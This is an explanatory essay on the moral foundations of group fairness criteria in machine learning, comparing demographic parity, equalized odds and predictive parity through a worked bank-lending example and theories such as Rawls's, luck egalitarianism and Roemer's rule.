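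If records measure people accurately ("what you see is what you get"), a decision-maker can provably achieve fairness by treating people with similar records similarly. If the groups don't really differ ("we're all equal"), a decision-maker can provably avoid discrimination between them by giving each group the same distribution of decisions, as demographic parity does. Each policy goes wrong when its assumption is false. Suppose two groups of applicants differ somewhat in preparation, and a biased test doubles the apparent difference. A college that treats equal scores equally carries the exaggeration into its admissions. A college that admits both groups at the same rate ignores the real difference, and so turns away some better-prepared applicants in favour of worse-prepared ones.

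### Which criterion suits which assumption

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) uses this framework to compare criteria. It writes Y′ for the true quality, Y for the recorded outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. For a defendant, Y′ is whether he commits another crime and Y is whether he is recorded as committing one. These can differ systematically. The paper cites evidence that black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime.

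Their test for discrimination is "disparity amplification". A model amplifies a disparity if the gap between the groups' predictions is larger than the gap between their true qualities:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | G = A) − P(Y′ = 1 | G = B)|

On this account, an assumption about the world supports a criterion if it implies both that every model meeting the criterion avoids amplification and that a model predicting Y′ perfectly meets the criterion. The second condition is meant to stop a criterion from ruling out accurate predictions.

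By this standard, "we're all equal" supports demographic parity. If the groups have the same true qualities, any gap in predictions is an amplification, and a perfect model would produce no gap. "What you see is what you get" supports equalized odds. If the records are accurate and both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f, the gap in predictions is |t − f| times the gap in base rates, so it can't exceed the gap in base rates.

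Neither assumption supports predictive parity. Our bank satisfies predictive parity, yet its lending rates differ by 16.7 percentage points, while the base rates differ by only 10. The bank therefore amplifies the disparity if the records are accurate, and amplifies it even more if the groups are really equal. A bank using a different model could do worse. It could lend to 200 people in A, of whom 120 repay, and 100 in B, of whom 60 repay, and refuse 100 people in A, of whom 70 would have defaulted, and 200 in B, of whom 140 would have defaulted. In both groups, 60% of borrowers repay and 70% of those refused would have defaulted, so the bank satisfies predictive parity, but its lending rates differ by 33.3 points. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the gap under predictive parity can be arbitrarily close to 100 points, whatever the base rates, as long as both groups include repayers and defaulters.

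They also calculate how much demographic parity reduces accuracy when the groups are not equal. The model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most 1 minus half the gap in true qualities. With accurate records and a gap of 10 points, the maximum is 95%. If the bank lends to exactly the 150 repayers in A, it must also lend to 150 people in B, including 30 who will default.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither assumption is likely to be exactly true in practice. They therefore introduce a number α, between 0 and 1, for the share of the recorded gap that reflects a real one. Their test allows the gap in predictions to be at most α times the gap in recorded outcomes. If half of the bank's 10-point gap is real, its lending rates may differ by up to 5 points. This is more believable for most data, but an auditor still needs a value for α and cannot get it from the bank's own records.

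The case against predictive parity depends on how well disparity amplification works as a test of discrimination. Someone who mainly wants predictions to be equally reliable for everyone may not care how large the gap in lending rates is, and Yeom and Tschantz leave open whether some other test would support predictive parity. Their test also misses some obvious unfairness. If half of each group is qualified, a model can be right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other without producing a gap in lending rates. They accept this, and say the test can show that a model has a problem but not that it has none.

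### A factual question and a moral one

Friedler and colleagues observe that "we're all equal" can mean two things. It can mean that the groups really are the same in the qualities that matter, or that they differ but the decision-maker should treat them as the same because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They use one axiom for both meanings because the mathematics is the same, but which one we mean matters a great deal when deciding what is fair.

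In the lending example, the records suggest that 50% of A's applicants and 40% of B's would repay. Suppose debt collectors are quicker to report missed payments in the neighbourhoods where B's members live. Then at least part of the gap is an error, and an investigator could check a sample of accounts to find out how much. If correcting the error closed the gap completely, the bank would have reason to treat the groups as equal even if it cared only about repayment.

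Now suppose the records are accurate, and members of B default more often because they were shut out of good jobs in the past and have fewer savings. Checking more accounts will not help here. A defender of formal equality of opportunity will say that the bank may act on a real difference in the chance of repayment, and a luck egalitarian will say that B's applicants should not be disadvantaged by their bad luck. Williams's warrior society has the same structure. The competition measured strength accurately, but strength depended on childhood diet, and the question was whether it should decide who became a warrior.

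Two people can therefore support demographic parity for different reasons. One would give it up if an audit showed that the records were accurate, while the other would not. If both say only that "we're all equal", they may not notice that they disagree.

The same applies to the other assumption, that what you see is what you get. A luck egalitarian can accept it and still reject equalized odds, because getting from accurate records to equalized odds also requires the premise that a real difference between groups justifies a difference in how the model treats them. Yeom and Tschantz build this premise into their definition of disparity amplification, which allows a gap in predictions no larger than the gap in true qualities. The premise is reasonable for some decisions, but it is a moral premise that no fact about the data implies.

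Changing what the records are supposed to measure can sometimes hide the moral question inside the factual one. Friedler and colleagues describe three colleges. The first wants students with high attainment now, and the second wants students with high potential at birth. The third wants to offset class differences, so it tries to imagine what each applicant would have been like with an equal background. The same exam result could be an accurate record of attainment but a badly distorted record of potential at birth. Whether a test is biased depends on what it is meant to measure, and choosing that is partly a moral decision. Friedler and colleagues connect this choice to Roemer's question of how late in a person's development society should keep levelling the playing field. Once a college has decided what it is looking for, whether its records are accurate is a factual question again.

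### Fair equality of chances

Heidari and colleagues' framework ties each criterion to either Rawls or luck egalitarianism. In later work, two of them and a philosopher dropped those labels. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, use three variables. J is the justifier, which may be need, responsibility, contribution or anything else that a theory of justice says should determine who gets what. G is membership of a socially salient group, meaning one that matters in many areas of social life, such as race or gender. U is the benefit or harm that the decision produces. A decision procedure satisfies fair equality of chances if, for every value j of the justifier and any two groups g and g′, the average benefit is the same:

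E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

The subtraction of deserved from actual utility has gone, and since it made no difference within a comparison, nothing is lost.

Loi and colleagues distinguish a just result from a fair procedure. Convicting an innocent person is an unjust result, and every real court will sometimes produce one. A court is unfair to black men, in their sense, if it convicts 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men. Convicting innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates would be unjust to them but not unfair in this sense, because birth dates have no social importance. A lottery is always fair by this standard, even if most of its winners deserve nothing. Loi and colleagues therefore present their principle as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a fair procedure.

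One objection is that a gap between groups may have an innocent explanation. Suppose an automated grader is bad at judging the work of young students, and one religious group has more young members. Some philosophers would say that the grader is biased against the young, not against the religious group. Loi and colleagues reply that the grader is still unfair to the religious group if the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society. They rely mainly on the intuition that lasting, unjustified gaps between socially important groups are wrong whatever causes them. A critic who thinks only the cause matters will not share that intuition.

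Filling in the principle's variables produces a familiar criterion. Their example for equalized odds is a city that gives cash to keep children in school. They assume that the children who should receive it are exactly those who would otherwise drop out. Dropping out is the justifier (J = Y) and the cash is the benefit (U = Ŷ), so the principle requires equalized odds. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that, if black children are more likely to drop out, the white children who receive the money under equalized odds will, on average, have needed it less than the black children who do.

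The example for predictive parity is less natural. A company lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars and advises each client whether the risk of a fatal crash is low enough. Loi and colleagues suppose that clients whom the company advised to race have a moral claim to survive, and that clients who ignored a warning have no comparable claim. The advice is then the justifier (J = Ŷ) and survival is the benefit (U = Y). They admit that they picked this moral theory to fit the criterion and that it is not fully plausible. They also accept that the principle may rarely support either criterion, because it does so only in special cases like these two, where the decision or the outcome is the benefit and the other is the justifier.

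That openness is a strength of the approach, but it also shows that the principle can settle little on its own. Someone must first supply a theory of who ought to get what, which is what Rawls, the luck egalitarians and the defenders of desert mostly disagree about.

### Choosing the parts separately

Baumann (2025) takes the separation further in a chapter of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* written with Corinna Hertweck, Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz. He breaks a group criterion into four choices: how to measure benefit, which groups to compare, what justifies inequality between people (the "claim differentiator") and what pattern the benefits should follow. The claim differentiator can again be nothing, Y or Ŷ, which gives demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity respectively. The standard criteria also fix the other three choices, usually without anyone mentioning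 it.

According to Baumann, a bank that adopts true-positive-rate parity for men and women makes three assumptions: that a loan is worth the same to everyone in the comparison, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that the rates must be equal even if this leaves both men and women worse off. A critic can reject one of these assumptions and keep the others.

To measure benefit, Baumann assigns a value to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. In one example, an expensive drug improves the last year of dying cancer patients unless it causes side effects. He counts a year with untreated cancer as a loss of 0.4 healthy years, a year with side effects as a loss of 0.8, and a year of successful treatment as no loss. On these figures, the drug is worth taking only if the chance of side effects is at most 50%. He supposes that minority patients are more likely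 to have side effects because the clinical trials did not represent them well. A hospital that equalised treatment rates would then have to give the drug to minority patients whom it could expect to harm. Demographic parity does not reflect this harm because, under that criterion, treatment counts as a benefit for everyone who receives it.

Earlier frameworks had mostly taken the choice of a pattern of justice for granted. Besides equality, Baumann includes three options: maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible; prioritarianism, which maximises total benefit but gives extra weight to the worst-off group; and sufficientarianism, which requires only that every group reach some minimum. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes the same way of measuring benefit and the same three alternatives to equality.

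These choices can reverse the verdict on our bank. Suppose that a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, a default −1 and a refusal 0. The average benefit is 0.30 in A, where 120 borrowers repay and 30 default, and 0.20 in B, where 80 repay and 20 default. To reach demographic parity by lending more to B, the bank would have to approve 50 of B's low scorers, of whom 10 would repay and 40 would default. B's average would fall to 0.10. The bank could instead equalise the average benefit by refusing 50 of A's high scorers, which would lower A's average to 0.20 without helping B. Philosophers raise such cases against equality in what they call the levelling-down objection. Under maximin, the bank's original policy is the best it can do with this model, even though it fails both demographic parity and equalized odds.

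That result depends on how much a default harms the borrower. If the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit of a repaid loan, low scorers gain from loans on average, and under maximin the bank should lend to them too. To make that choice on fairness grounds, the bank would need to know what happens to people after they default, which none of the standard criteria takes into account.

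## Demographic parity and the correction of unchosen disadvantage

Demographic parity already influences hiring in the United States through the 80% test, which comes from federal hiring guidelines of 1978. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) notes that companies selling automated hiring tools treat the test as a hard requirement, although it is only a rule of thumb for when an employer might be liable for discrimination.

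An employer can follow demographic parity without a view on why equal selection rates would be fair. One possible reason is that all applicants deserve the same thing. Another is that the groups are equally qualified but their records make them look unequal. A third is that one group really is less qualified, but only because of circumstances that should not count against its members. These reasons come from different moral theories, and someone who accepts one may reject the others.

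### If everyone deserves the same

In Heidari and colleagues' framework, people with the same deserved utility D must have the same prospects of advantage, U = A − D, whatever their circumstances z. Their Proposition 2 states that this requirement is equivalent to demographic parity if everyone deserves the same and the benefit is the decision itself. To prove it, set D = 1 for everyone and A = Ŷ. The requirement is then that, for every u and any two sets of circumstances z and z′:

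P(Ŷ − 1 ≤ u | z, D = 1) = P(Ŷ − 1 ≤ u | z′, D = 1)

Everyone has D = 1, so we can drop that condition. Adding 1 to both sides of each inequality gives:

P(Ŷ ≤ u + 1 | z) = P(Ŷ ≤ u + 1 | z′)

Since Ŷ is 0 or 1, U can only be −1 or 0. At u = 0, both probabilities are 1, so the equation always holds. At u = −1, the equation becomes P(Ŷ = 0 | z) = P(Ŷ = 0 | z′), so the groups have equal refusal rates and therefore equal approval rates. Each step also holds in reverse, so the two conditions are equivalent.

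The proof is correct, but it assumes that everyone deserves the same, which is hardly Rawls's view. He allowed differences in talent and willingness to justify different prospects. The survey *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) still repeats the result under the title "Group Fairness as Rawls' EOP" (equality of opportunity). *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) links demographic parity to "collectivist egalitarianism", which fits the premise better. So does equality of outcomes, and Heidari and colleagues themselves remark that demographic parity can also be understood that way.

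Their own example does not fit the proposition. They imagine an invasive medical examination worth 1 to patients who have a disease and −1 to patients who don't, while avoiding it is worth −1 to sick patients and 1 to healthy ones. All patients deserve the best result. The benefit here is a correct decision, not an examination, so equalising it between groups gives accuracy parity. If the disease is more common in one group, a perfect doctor will examine a larger share of that group, which violates demographic parity.

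Hertweck and colleagues give a better example, in which an algorithm decides where to send rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved might give the city group ten times the chance of rescue. They argue that everyone needs rescue equally and that, when lives are at stake, nobody should be held responsible for living somewhere less crowded. They conclude that the groups should have equal chances, even if no injustice influenced where they live. They admit that the number of lives saved matters too, and would accept a compromise between the two aims.

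This is a good argument for equal chances, but it applies to individuals as much as to groups. A rescue service could equalise the two groups' rates by searching hard for the few members of the suburban group who live in the city, while still neglecting the suburbs. Anyone who thinks all residents have an equal claim to rescue should object to that. The argument is also hard to extend to loans, since few people think everyone deserves a loan even if they can't repay it, so a defender of demographic parity in lending will usually need a different reason.

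### Distorted records and unequal lives

Hertweck and colleagues take a case from Reuben Binns in which a bank's records show women repaying loans less often than men. Binns gives two possible explanations. Lenders may have been more willing to let men pay late, so equally reliable men and women have different credit histories. Or women may be more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder.

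Hertweck and colleagues separate such explanations by adding people's potential at birth to the framework of Friedler and colleagues, as a stage before their actual abilities. They call what Friedler and colleagues term structural bias "measurement bias", which includes lenders' leniency towards men. "Life's bias", such as the burden of single parenthood, makes groups with the same potential develop different abilities.

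If measurement bias explains the whole gap, even a bank that cares only about repayment has a reason to equalise its lending rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) therefore recommends demographic parity when flawed measurement makes the recorded outcome unreliable. Correcting the records, where possible, would be better still, because equalising rates can give loans to the right number of women without necessarily selecting those most likely to repay.

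If single parenthood explains the gap, a luck egalitarian can argue by analogy. People no more control the circumstances in which they grow up than they control how others measure them. If it is unfair to make them pay for errors in measurement, it seems unfair to make them pay for those circumstances as well. (A luck egalitarian would still need to ask how far becoming a single parent was a choice, and how much that choice should cost.)

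Rawls's principle can also support equal rates if talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) explains that researchers who treat demographic parity as Rawlsian make this assumption. Every group would then succeed at the same rate in a competition that judged people only by talent and motivation. But Rawls wanted people to have fair chances to develop their abilities from childhood, and an algorithm makes its decision too late to provide them. Equal rates reproduce one result of a fair upbringing without giving anyone the skills or savings it would have produced.

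Hertweck and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should use demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and there is either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias. The word "unjust" matters because theories of justice disagree about which influences on people's lives are unjust. A luck egalitarian, for example, accepts a gap in ability if it comes entirely from choices for which people are fully responsible.

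It is doubtful whether a gap between whole groups could result from choices for which their members are responsible. If two groups have the same potential but one makes worse choices on average, something must have caused the difference, and its members can hardly be responsible for that cause. Hertweck and colleagues reply that other theories of justice count more gaps as just. Some philosophers hold that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this raises the children's test scores and is more common in some cultures than in others. On that view, a gap in scores can be just even though no child chose it, and such a gap gives no reason to equalise admission rates.

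### From equal ranks to equal rates

Roemer's rule links luck egalitarianism to demographic parity more exactly. It compares people by their rank for effort within their own group. Let π be a person's rank, from 0 to 1, and let r_A(π) and r_B(π) be the chances that a member of A and a member of B, respectively, get a loan at that rank. If the loan is the benefit, the rule requires r_A(π) = r_B(π) at every rank.

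Ranks are spread evenly within each group by definition, since exactly a tenth of any group is in its top tenth. A group's lending rate is therefore the plain average of its members' chances over all ranks:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = ∫₀¹ r_A(π) dπ = ∫₀¹ r_B(π) dπ = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The middle step holds because the two functions are equal everywhere. So any policy that satisfies Roemer's rule also satisfies demographic parity, even if the groups differ greatly in average effort.

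A bank with unequal lending rates has broken Roemer's rule, but a bank with equal rates may have broken it too. Suppose a bank lends to the half of group A that made the most effort and the half of group B that made the least. Both lending rates are 50%, but at every rank of effort, a member of one group gets a loan and the equally ranked member of the other does not.

The derivation also depends on treating the loan as the benefit. If what matters is how well people's lives go, and some loans leave borrowers worse off, then people of equal rank may need different decisions to have the same prospects.

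### Fifty more loans

The bank in the lending example approves 150 of 300 applicants in A and 100 of 300 in B. Suppose that, within each group, credit scores reflect effort. The bank could then follow Roemer's rule by lending to the top half of each group, which means the 150 high scorers in A, and the 100 high scorers and 50 of the low scorers in B. It could pick those 50 by lot because all the low scorers have the same score.

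Other policies also equalise the lending rates, but at different people's expense:

| Policy | Loans (A / B) | Defaults (A / B) | Repayers refused (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 150 / 100 | 30 / 20 | 30 / 40 |
| Lend more to B | 150 / 150 | 30 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| Keep the total at 250 loans | 125 / 125 | 25 / 40 | 50 / 35 |
| Lend less to A | 100 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 70 / 40 |

Lending more to B adds 40 defaults, which triples the group's defaults and cuts its repayment rate from 80% to 60%. If the bank can make only 250 loans, it has to refuse 25 high scorers in A, 20 of whom would have repaid, to lend to 25 low scorers in B, only 5 of whom will repay.

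*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* lists two standard objections to demographic parity, that it is unmeritocratic and that it is inefficient. Both apply when the number of loans is fixed. A luck egalitarian can answer the first objection by saying that members of A owe part of their higher scores to good luck. That may be true of A on average, but the 25 people who lose their loans may include some who grew up as poor as anyone in B.

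A luck egalitarian thinks that B's applicants should not be worse off because of bad luck, but it does not follow that the bank should pay to correct this. Hertweck and colleagues describe an institutional version of the theory, on which an inequality is unjust if people are not responsible for it and feasible institutions could have prevented or redressed it. That makes the inequality mainly a matter for the government. To break even on the 50 extra loans, the bank would have to earn four times as much from each repaid loan as it loses on each default. It would more likely recover the losses by charging all its customers higher interest, so poor borrowers in A would help pay to offset B's disadvantages. A public guarantee for the loans, funded by progressive taxes, would be easier to defend.

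The 40 people who default are also harmed. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a borrower with bad credit who gets a loan at a ruinous interest rate, defaults, and is offered even worse terms the next time. Defaulting on an ordinary loan can start the same spiral. The default is bad option luck, the result of a deliberate gamble, only if the borrower knew the odds, and a bank that expects four in five of these loans to fail may not disclose that. If borrowers default because of low wages they did not choose, leaving them with the debt adds to their bad luck.

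A luck egalitarian therefore has good reason to prefer a grant, a lower interest rate or repayments that depend on income. These would reduce the disadvantage itself, whereas a loan on ordinary terms may increase it. Demographic parity measures only how many people get the loan.

### When accurate decisions are fair despite injustice

Hertweck and colleagues reject their own general rule because of two counterexamples. Equal rates seem right in the flood case, which involves no injustice, but wrong in another case where there is serious injustice.

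They imagine a painful, life-shortening disorder. Babies in every group are equally likely to have it unless their mothers breathe certain pollutants during pregnancy, which raises the risk. Discrimination has kept one group poor, so more of its mothers live near the factories that emit the pollutants. A therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child migraines about once a month. A test shows with perfect accuracy which babies need the therapy. Doctors who follow the test will treat the poorer group more often.

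The general rule implies that the doctors should treat both groups at the same rate, because the groups had equal potential and an injustice made them unequal. But equal rates would require the doctors either to withhold treatment from a child who needs it or to treat a child who does not need it, causing migraines, and neither would make anyone better off. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this differs from the usual utilitarian argument, in which a gain to some people outweighs a loss to others. In this case, no individual has any reason to prefer a less accurate decision.

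The same reasoning can apply to loans. Even a bank that predicted repayment perfectly could raise B's lending rate to 50% only by lending to 30 people who would default. If defaulting would leave those 30 worse off, they have no complaint about being refused, though they may still have a serious complaint against the society that left them unable to repay. If the loan would help them on balance despite the default, they might have a complaint against the bank as well.

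One could object that the therapy is an unusual case, since it harms most of the people who might receive it. Hertweck and colleagues answer that many other apparent benefits can do harm. A student may do badly at a university that is too demanding, and a paroled prisoner may reoffend and return to prison with a worse record. The reply is convincing as an argument that no universal rule connects injustice with demographic parity, but it is less helpful for real predictions, which are imperfect. Our bank refuses 40 people in B who would have repaid, which gives them a reason for complaint that none of the patients has.

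### Equal rates for the wrong people

Dwork and colleagues describe several ways to achieve demographic parity while treating people badly. Suppose that one community steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of society does the reverse. An employer who looks for talent among finance students may hire equally from both groups, but it will get the first community's weaker candidates and overlook its best ones because it ignores group membership.

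Other cases involve bad faith. A firm could deliberately select unqualified members of a minority and then use their failure to justify rejecting others. Dwork and colleagues report that firms whose hiring is audited apparently do something similar, interviewing enough minority candidates but taking less care to invite the strongest. An advertiser could also show an advert to both groups equally often, but choose people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other.

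These cases show that demographic parity is not enough for fairness, but not that fairness never requires it. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt and colleagues and judged the case against demographic parity "rather weak". That seems right if a lender can combine equal approval rates with a rule for choosing within each group, such as Roemer's.

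Dwork and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which would require equal rates between the groups and similar treatment for similar members of the same group. They also suggest treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as comparable to the strongest members of the other group, even if their measured qualifications differ. They attribute this reasoning to one philosophy of affirmative action, which holds that the usual measure misses potential that people could not develop because they lacked resources.

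The further requirement matters most when demographic parity becomes a target. Lenders are then tempted to make the careless selections that Hardt and colleagues warned of, because doing so is cheaper than finding out which low scorers would repay. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines when fairness metrics keep their moral value after they become constraints on a system.

Luck egalitarians also object that demographic parity ignores choices within groups. Suppose two low scorers in B apply for a loan. One lost her job when a factory closed, and the other gambled away his wages. Giving the loan to either one satisfies demographic parity, but a luck egalitarian sees a large difference between them. Demographic parity also does nothing for a member of A who lost her job in the same factory. And if the bank uses a finer score and gives the extra loans to the best-placed applicants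 in B, the help may go to those least affected by bad luck.

### The crime forecasts

Heidari and colleagues lose the same information when they turn Roemer's rule into a practical measure. They average each group's utility over all its ranks and choose the model with the highest average for the worse-off group. They point out that nobody then has to specify what each person deserves. But the measure also cannot distinguish a policy that helps those who made the most effort from one that helps those who made the least.

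This is the measure that they tried out on American crime data. Let y be a community's recorded safety, from 0 to 1, and ŷ the forecast. The utilities that they invented were:

- for mostly white communities, 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ
- for all other communities, 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y

The existing method with which they compared their own does not aim at equal rates, so its poor result is no evidence against demographic parity. (The comparison favoured their own method anyway, since it maximises the quantity compared.)

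The formulas also raise doubt about which group was worse off. If every forecast were accurate, utility would be at most 1 in each mostly white community and at least 1 in every other community. A more optimistic forecast never helps a mostly white community and always helps the others. The existing method, as Heidari and colleagues write it, pushes forecasts upwards on average. The "disadvantaged group" whose welfare it damaged may therefore have been the mostly white communities, not the group they set out to protect.

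## Equalized odds and the outcome as a measure of desert

Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows a bank to lend to everyone who would repay and no one who would default, even if this gives the groups very different lending rates. Anyone who calls such a bank fair is assuming that the outcome Y determines what an applicant ought to get.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Heidari and colleagues state this assumption in their Proposition 1. They show that if the deserved utility D is the outcome Y and the actual utility A is the decision Ŷ, their version of Rawls's principle is equivalent to equalized odds.

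That principle gives people with the same D the same prospects of advantage, U = A − D. Substituting Ŷ for A and Y for D gives, for each outcome y, every u and any two sets of circumstances z and z′:

P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | z′, Y = y)

Everyone in a given comparison has the same outcome y, so we can add it to both sides of each inequality:

P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | z, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | z′, Y = y)

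For repayers, y = 1 and the advantage can only be −1 or 0. At u = 0 the equation always holds, because both probabilities are 1. At u = −1 it becomes P(Ŷ = 0 | z, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 0 | z′, Y = 1), so the bank must refuse the same share of repayers in each group. For defaulters, y = 0 and the advantage can only be 0 or 1. Only the equation at u = 0 imposes a constraint, which is that the bank must refuse the same share of defaulters in each group. Equal refusal rates mean equal approval rates, so the two conditions together give equalized odds. Each step also holds in reverse.

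The same proof would be valid if Y recorded whether applicants were left-handed, so all of its moral content comes from the premise that D = Y.

### Rawlsian or desert-based

Heidari and colleagues call the result Rawlsian, and Arif Khan and colleagues list equalized odds and demographic parity among the criteria that computer scientists use to express Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. Leben instead links true-positive-rate parity to desert. On his account, desert theorists want equal rates among people who are alike in the traits that result from their own work. A parole tool might therefore count prior convictions but not the education of a prisoner's parents, however well that predicts reoffending. In the broadest version of this idea, everyone who actually has the predicted trait deserves the prediction, which leads to true-positive-rate parity. Leben's invented parole tool violates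 this parity because it labels 93% of the white prisoners who would reoffend as high risk, but only 64% of the black prisoners who would.

Leben also describes Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing algorithms, which checks one half of equalized odds at a time. For punitive systems, it compares groups' false positive rates, the share of people not deserving punishment who are punished anyway. For systems that help people, it compares false negative rates, the share of people deserving help who don't get it. Leben objects that this allows groups to differ by any amount in the other kind of error, such as the mistaken release of dangerous prisoners.

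Rawls denied that people's shares should follow their moral desert, so rewarding desert does not make a criterion Rawlsian. He compared people of equal talent and willingness, but repayment also depends on income and background. If two equally able and conscientious borrowers lose their jobs in the same month, the one with rich parents is more likely to keep up the payments. Heidari and colleagues' rule that D must not depend on circumstances does not remove this advantage, because it lets D depend on Y, which z can influence.

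The Rawlsian reading of equalized odds, like that of demographic parity, assumes that talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups. If repayment measured only those two things, every group would then have the same base rate. A group's lending rate can be written as:

lending rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

When base rates are equal, equalized odds therefore also produces equal lending rates. It permits unequal lending rates only when base rates differ, and on this assumption base rates differ only if repayment reflects something besides talent and motivation. The Rawlsian reading of equalized odds thus fails whenever the criterion permits unequal lending rates, which demographic parity forbids.

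The desert reading has a similar difficulty. Leben divides what a person contributes to a joint venture into luck and work. If Alice puts in three dollars but worked for only one of them, and Bob puts in two dollars and worked for both, Leben's desert principle gives Bob two thirds of the proceeds. Repayment resembles the whole contribution, including the part due to luck, and Leben's libertarian rule treats a group's base rate as the group's contribution.

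Repayment fits formal equality of opportunity better, because it measures how well qualified a borrower is, regardless of how they became qualified. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that a bank needs customers who will repay, not customers who would have repaid in luckier circumstances. In other uses, the outcome may justify a benefit for a different reason. For example, in the city that Loi and colleagues imagined, children who would otherwise drop out of school get cash because they need it, not because they deserve it.

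### Putting talent in the formula

Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, try to encode Rawls's principle directly. Their system works on a Bayesian network, a model of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In their main example, talent and family wealth affect test scores, scores and wealth affect admission to a prestigious college, and college and wealth affect the chance of a good job. They require that for every level of talent j and every background s:

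P(good job | j, s) = P(good job | j)

Talent now plays the role that the outcome plays in equalized odds. The system does not change hiring, so employers can still choose the best-qualified candidates. It solves a set of linear equations to find admission rates that satisfy the equation.

Because wealth helps again at the hiring stage, the college must favour poor applicants over equally talented rich ones. Suppose that 80% of rich graduates and 60% of poor graduates get good jobs, while among people who did not attend, 40% of the rich and 20% of the poor do. If the college admits half of the talented rich applicants, 60% of them will get good jobs. To give talented poor applicants the same prospects, it must admit all of them. A college that gave equally talented applicants equal chances of admission would satisfy a parity criterion in admissions without satisfying Rawls's principle.

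Sometimes no admissible policy can fully meet the criterion. In an invented example about elections, the system may change only who gets campaign funding, and meeting the criterion would require seven of the eight funding probabilities to exceed 1, which is impossible. The closest possible policy lowers the chance of election for good leaders from political families from 74.1% to 68.2% and raises it for other good leaders from 42.3% to 62.6%.

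Talent is also hard to measure. For a dataset on Indian students, Liu and colleagues used early school marks as a stand-in for talent and changed who received internships. Among students with high marks, the chance of a good salary was 61.9% for men and 33.9% for women before the change, and 47.8% for both after it. Home life influences school marks, as they acknowledge, so using marks may reintroduce the bias they want to remove. They also deny that talented people deserve better jobs. On their reading of Rawls, talent matters because everyone gains when people have an incentive to develop it.

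### Equalizing the bank's error rates

The bank in the lending example uses a model with only two scores, so to meet equalized odds it has to choose at random among people with the same score. If a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns, its most profitable option is to refuse 13.8% of A's high scorers and accept 6.9% of B's low scorers. The numbers of people below are rounded averages.

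| | A, present policy | A, equalized odds | B, present policy | B, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 150 | 129 | 100 | 114 |
| Repaid | 120 | 103 | 80 | 83 |
| Defaults | 30 | 26 | 20 | 31 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 17.2% |

About 21 high scorers in A lose their loans, and 17 of them would have repaid. About 14 low scorers in B gain loans, of whom 3 will repay and 11 will default. The lending rates are still unequal, at 43.1% and 37.9%. The bank also no longer satisfies predictive parity, because 80% of its borrowers in A repay but only 73% of those in B do.

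To approve 80% of repayers in B, as it does in A, the bank would have to lend to 80 of B's low scorers. It would then approve 47% of B's defaulters, compared with 20% of A's. Because the model separates repayers from defaulters less well in B, the bank can equalize both rates with this model only by making its decisions in A less accurate.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when a system achieves equality by making a better-off group worse off, or by making everyone worse off. They are concerned with losses that help no one else. Our bank has no fixed number of loans, so it could lend to the 14 people in B without refusing anyone in A. Even if it could make only 250 loans, 14 of the 21 refusals would make room for borrowers in B and the other 7 would help nobody.

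Requiring only equal true-positive rates can produce a more extreme result. On the same assumption about profits, the bank meets this requirement most cheaply by refusing 25 high scorers in A, 20 of whom would have repaid. It then approves 66.7% of the applicants in each group who would repay, but nobody in B is better off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to what they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Researchers measure fairness as a gap between groups, so their methods can only aim at closing gaps, and a method that lowers the higher rate counts as a success. They give four reasons to reject this:

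- It harms members of the better-off group needlessly, which is especially serious in medicine. In cancer screening, a lower true positive rate means more missed cancers.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and adds to stigma.
- It wastes an opportunity to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is the aim of equality law and of most research on fair algorithms.
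- It conflicts with many theories of justice, including those on which equality is only one value among several.

Levelling down also occurred in the attempt to encode Rawls, so it is not unique to equalized odds. Liu and colleagues also tested their system on synthetic personnel data, using education as a proxy for talent. Among employees with doctorates, the system lowered the chance of a recent promotion from 40.2% for men and 36.5% for women to 34.8% for both.

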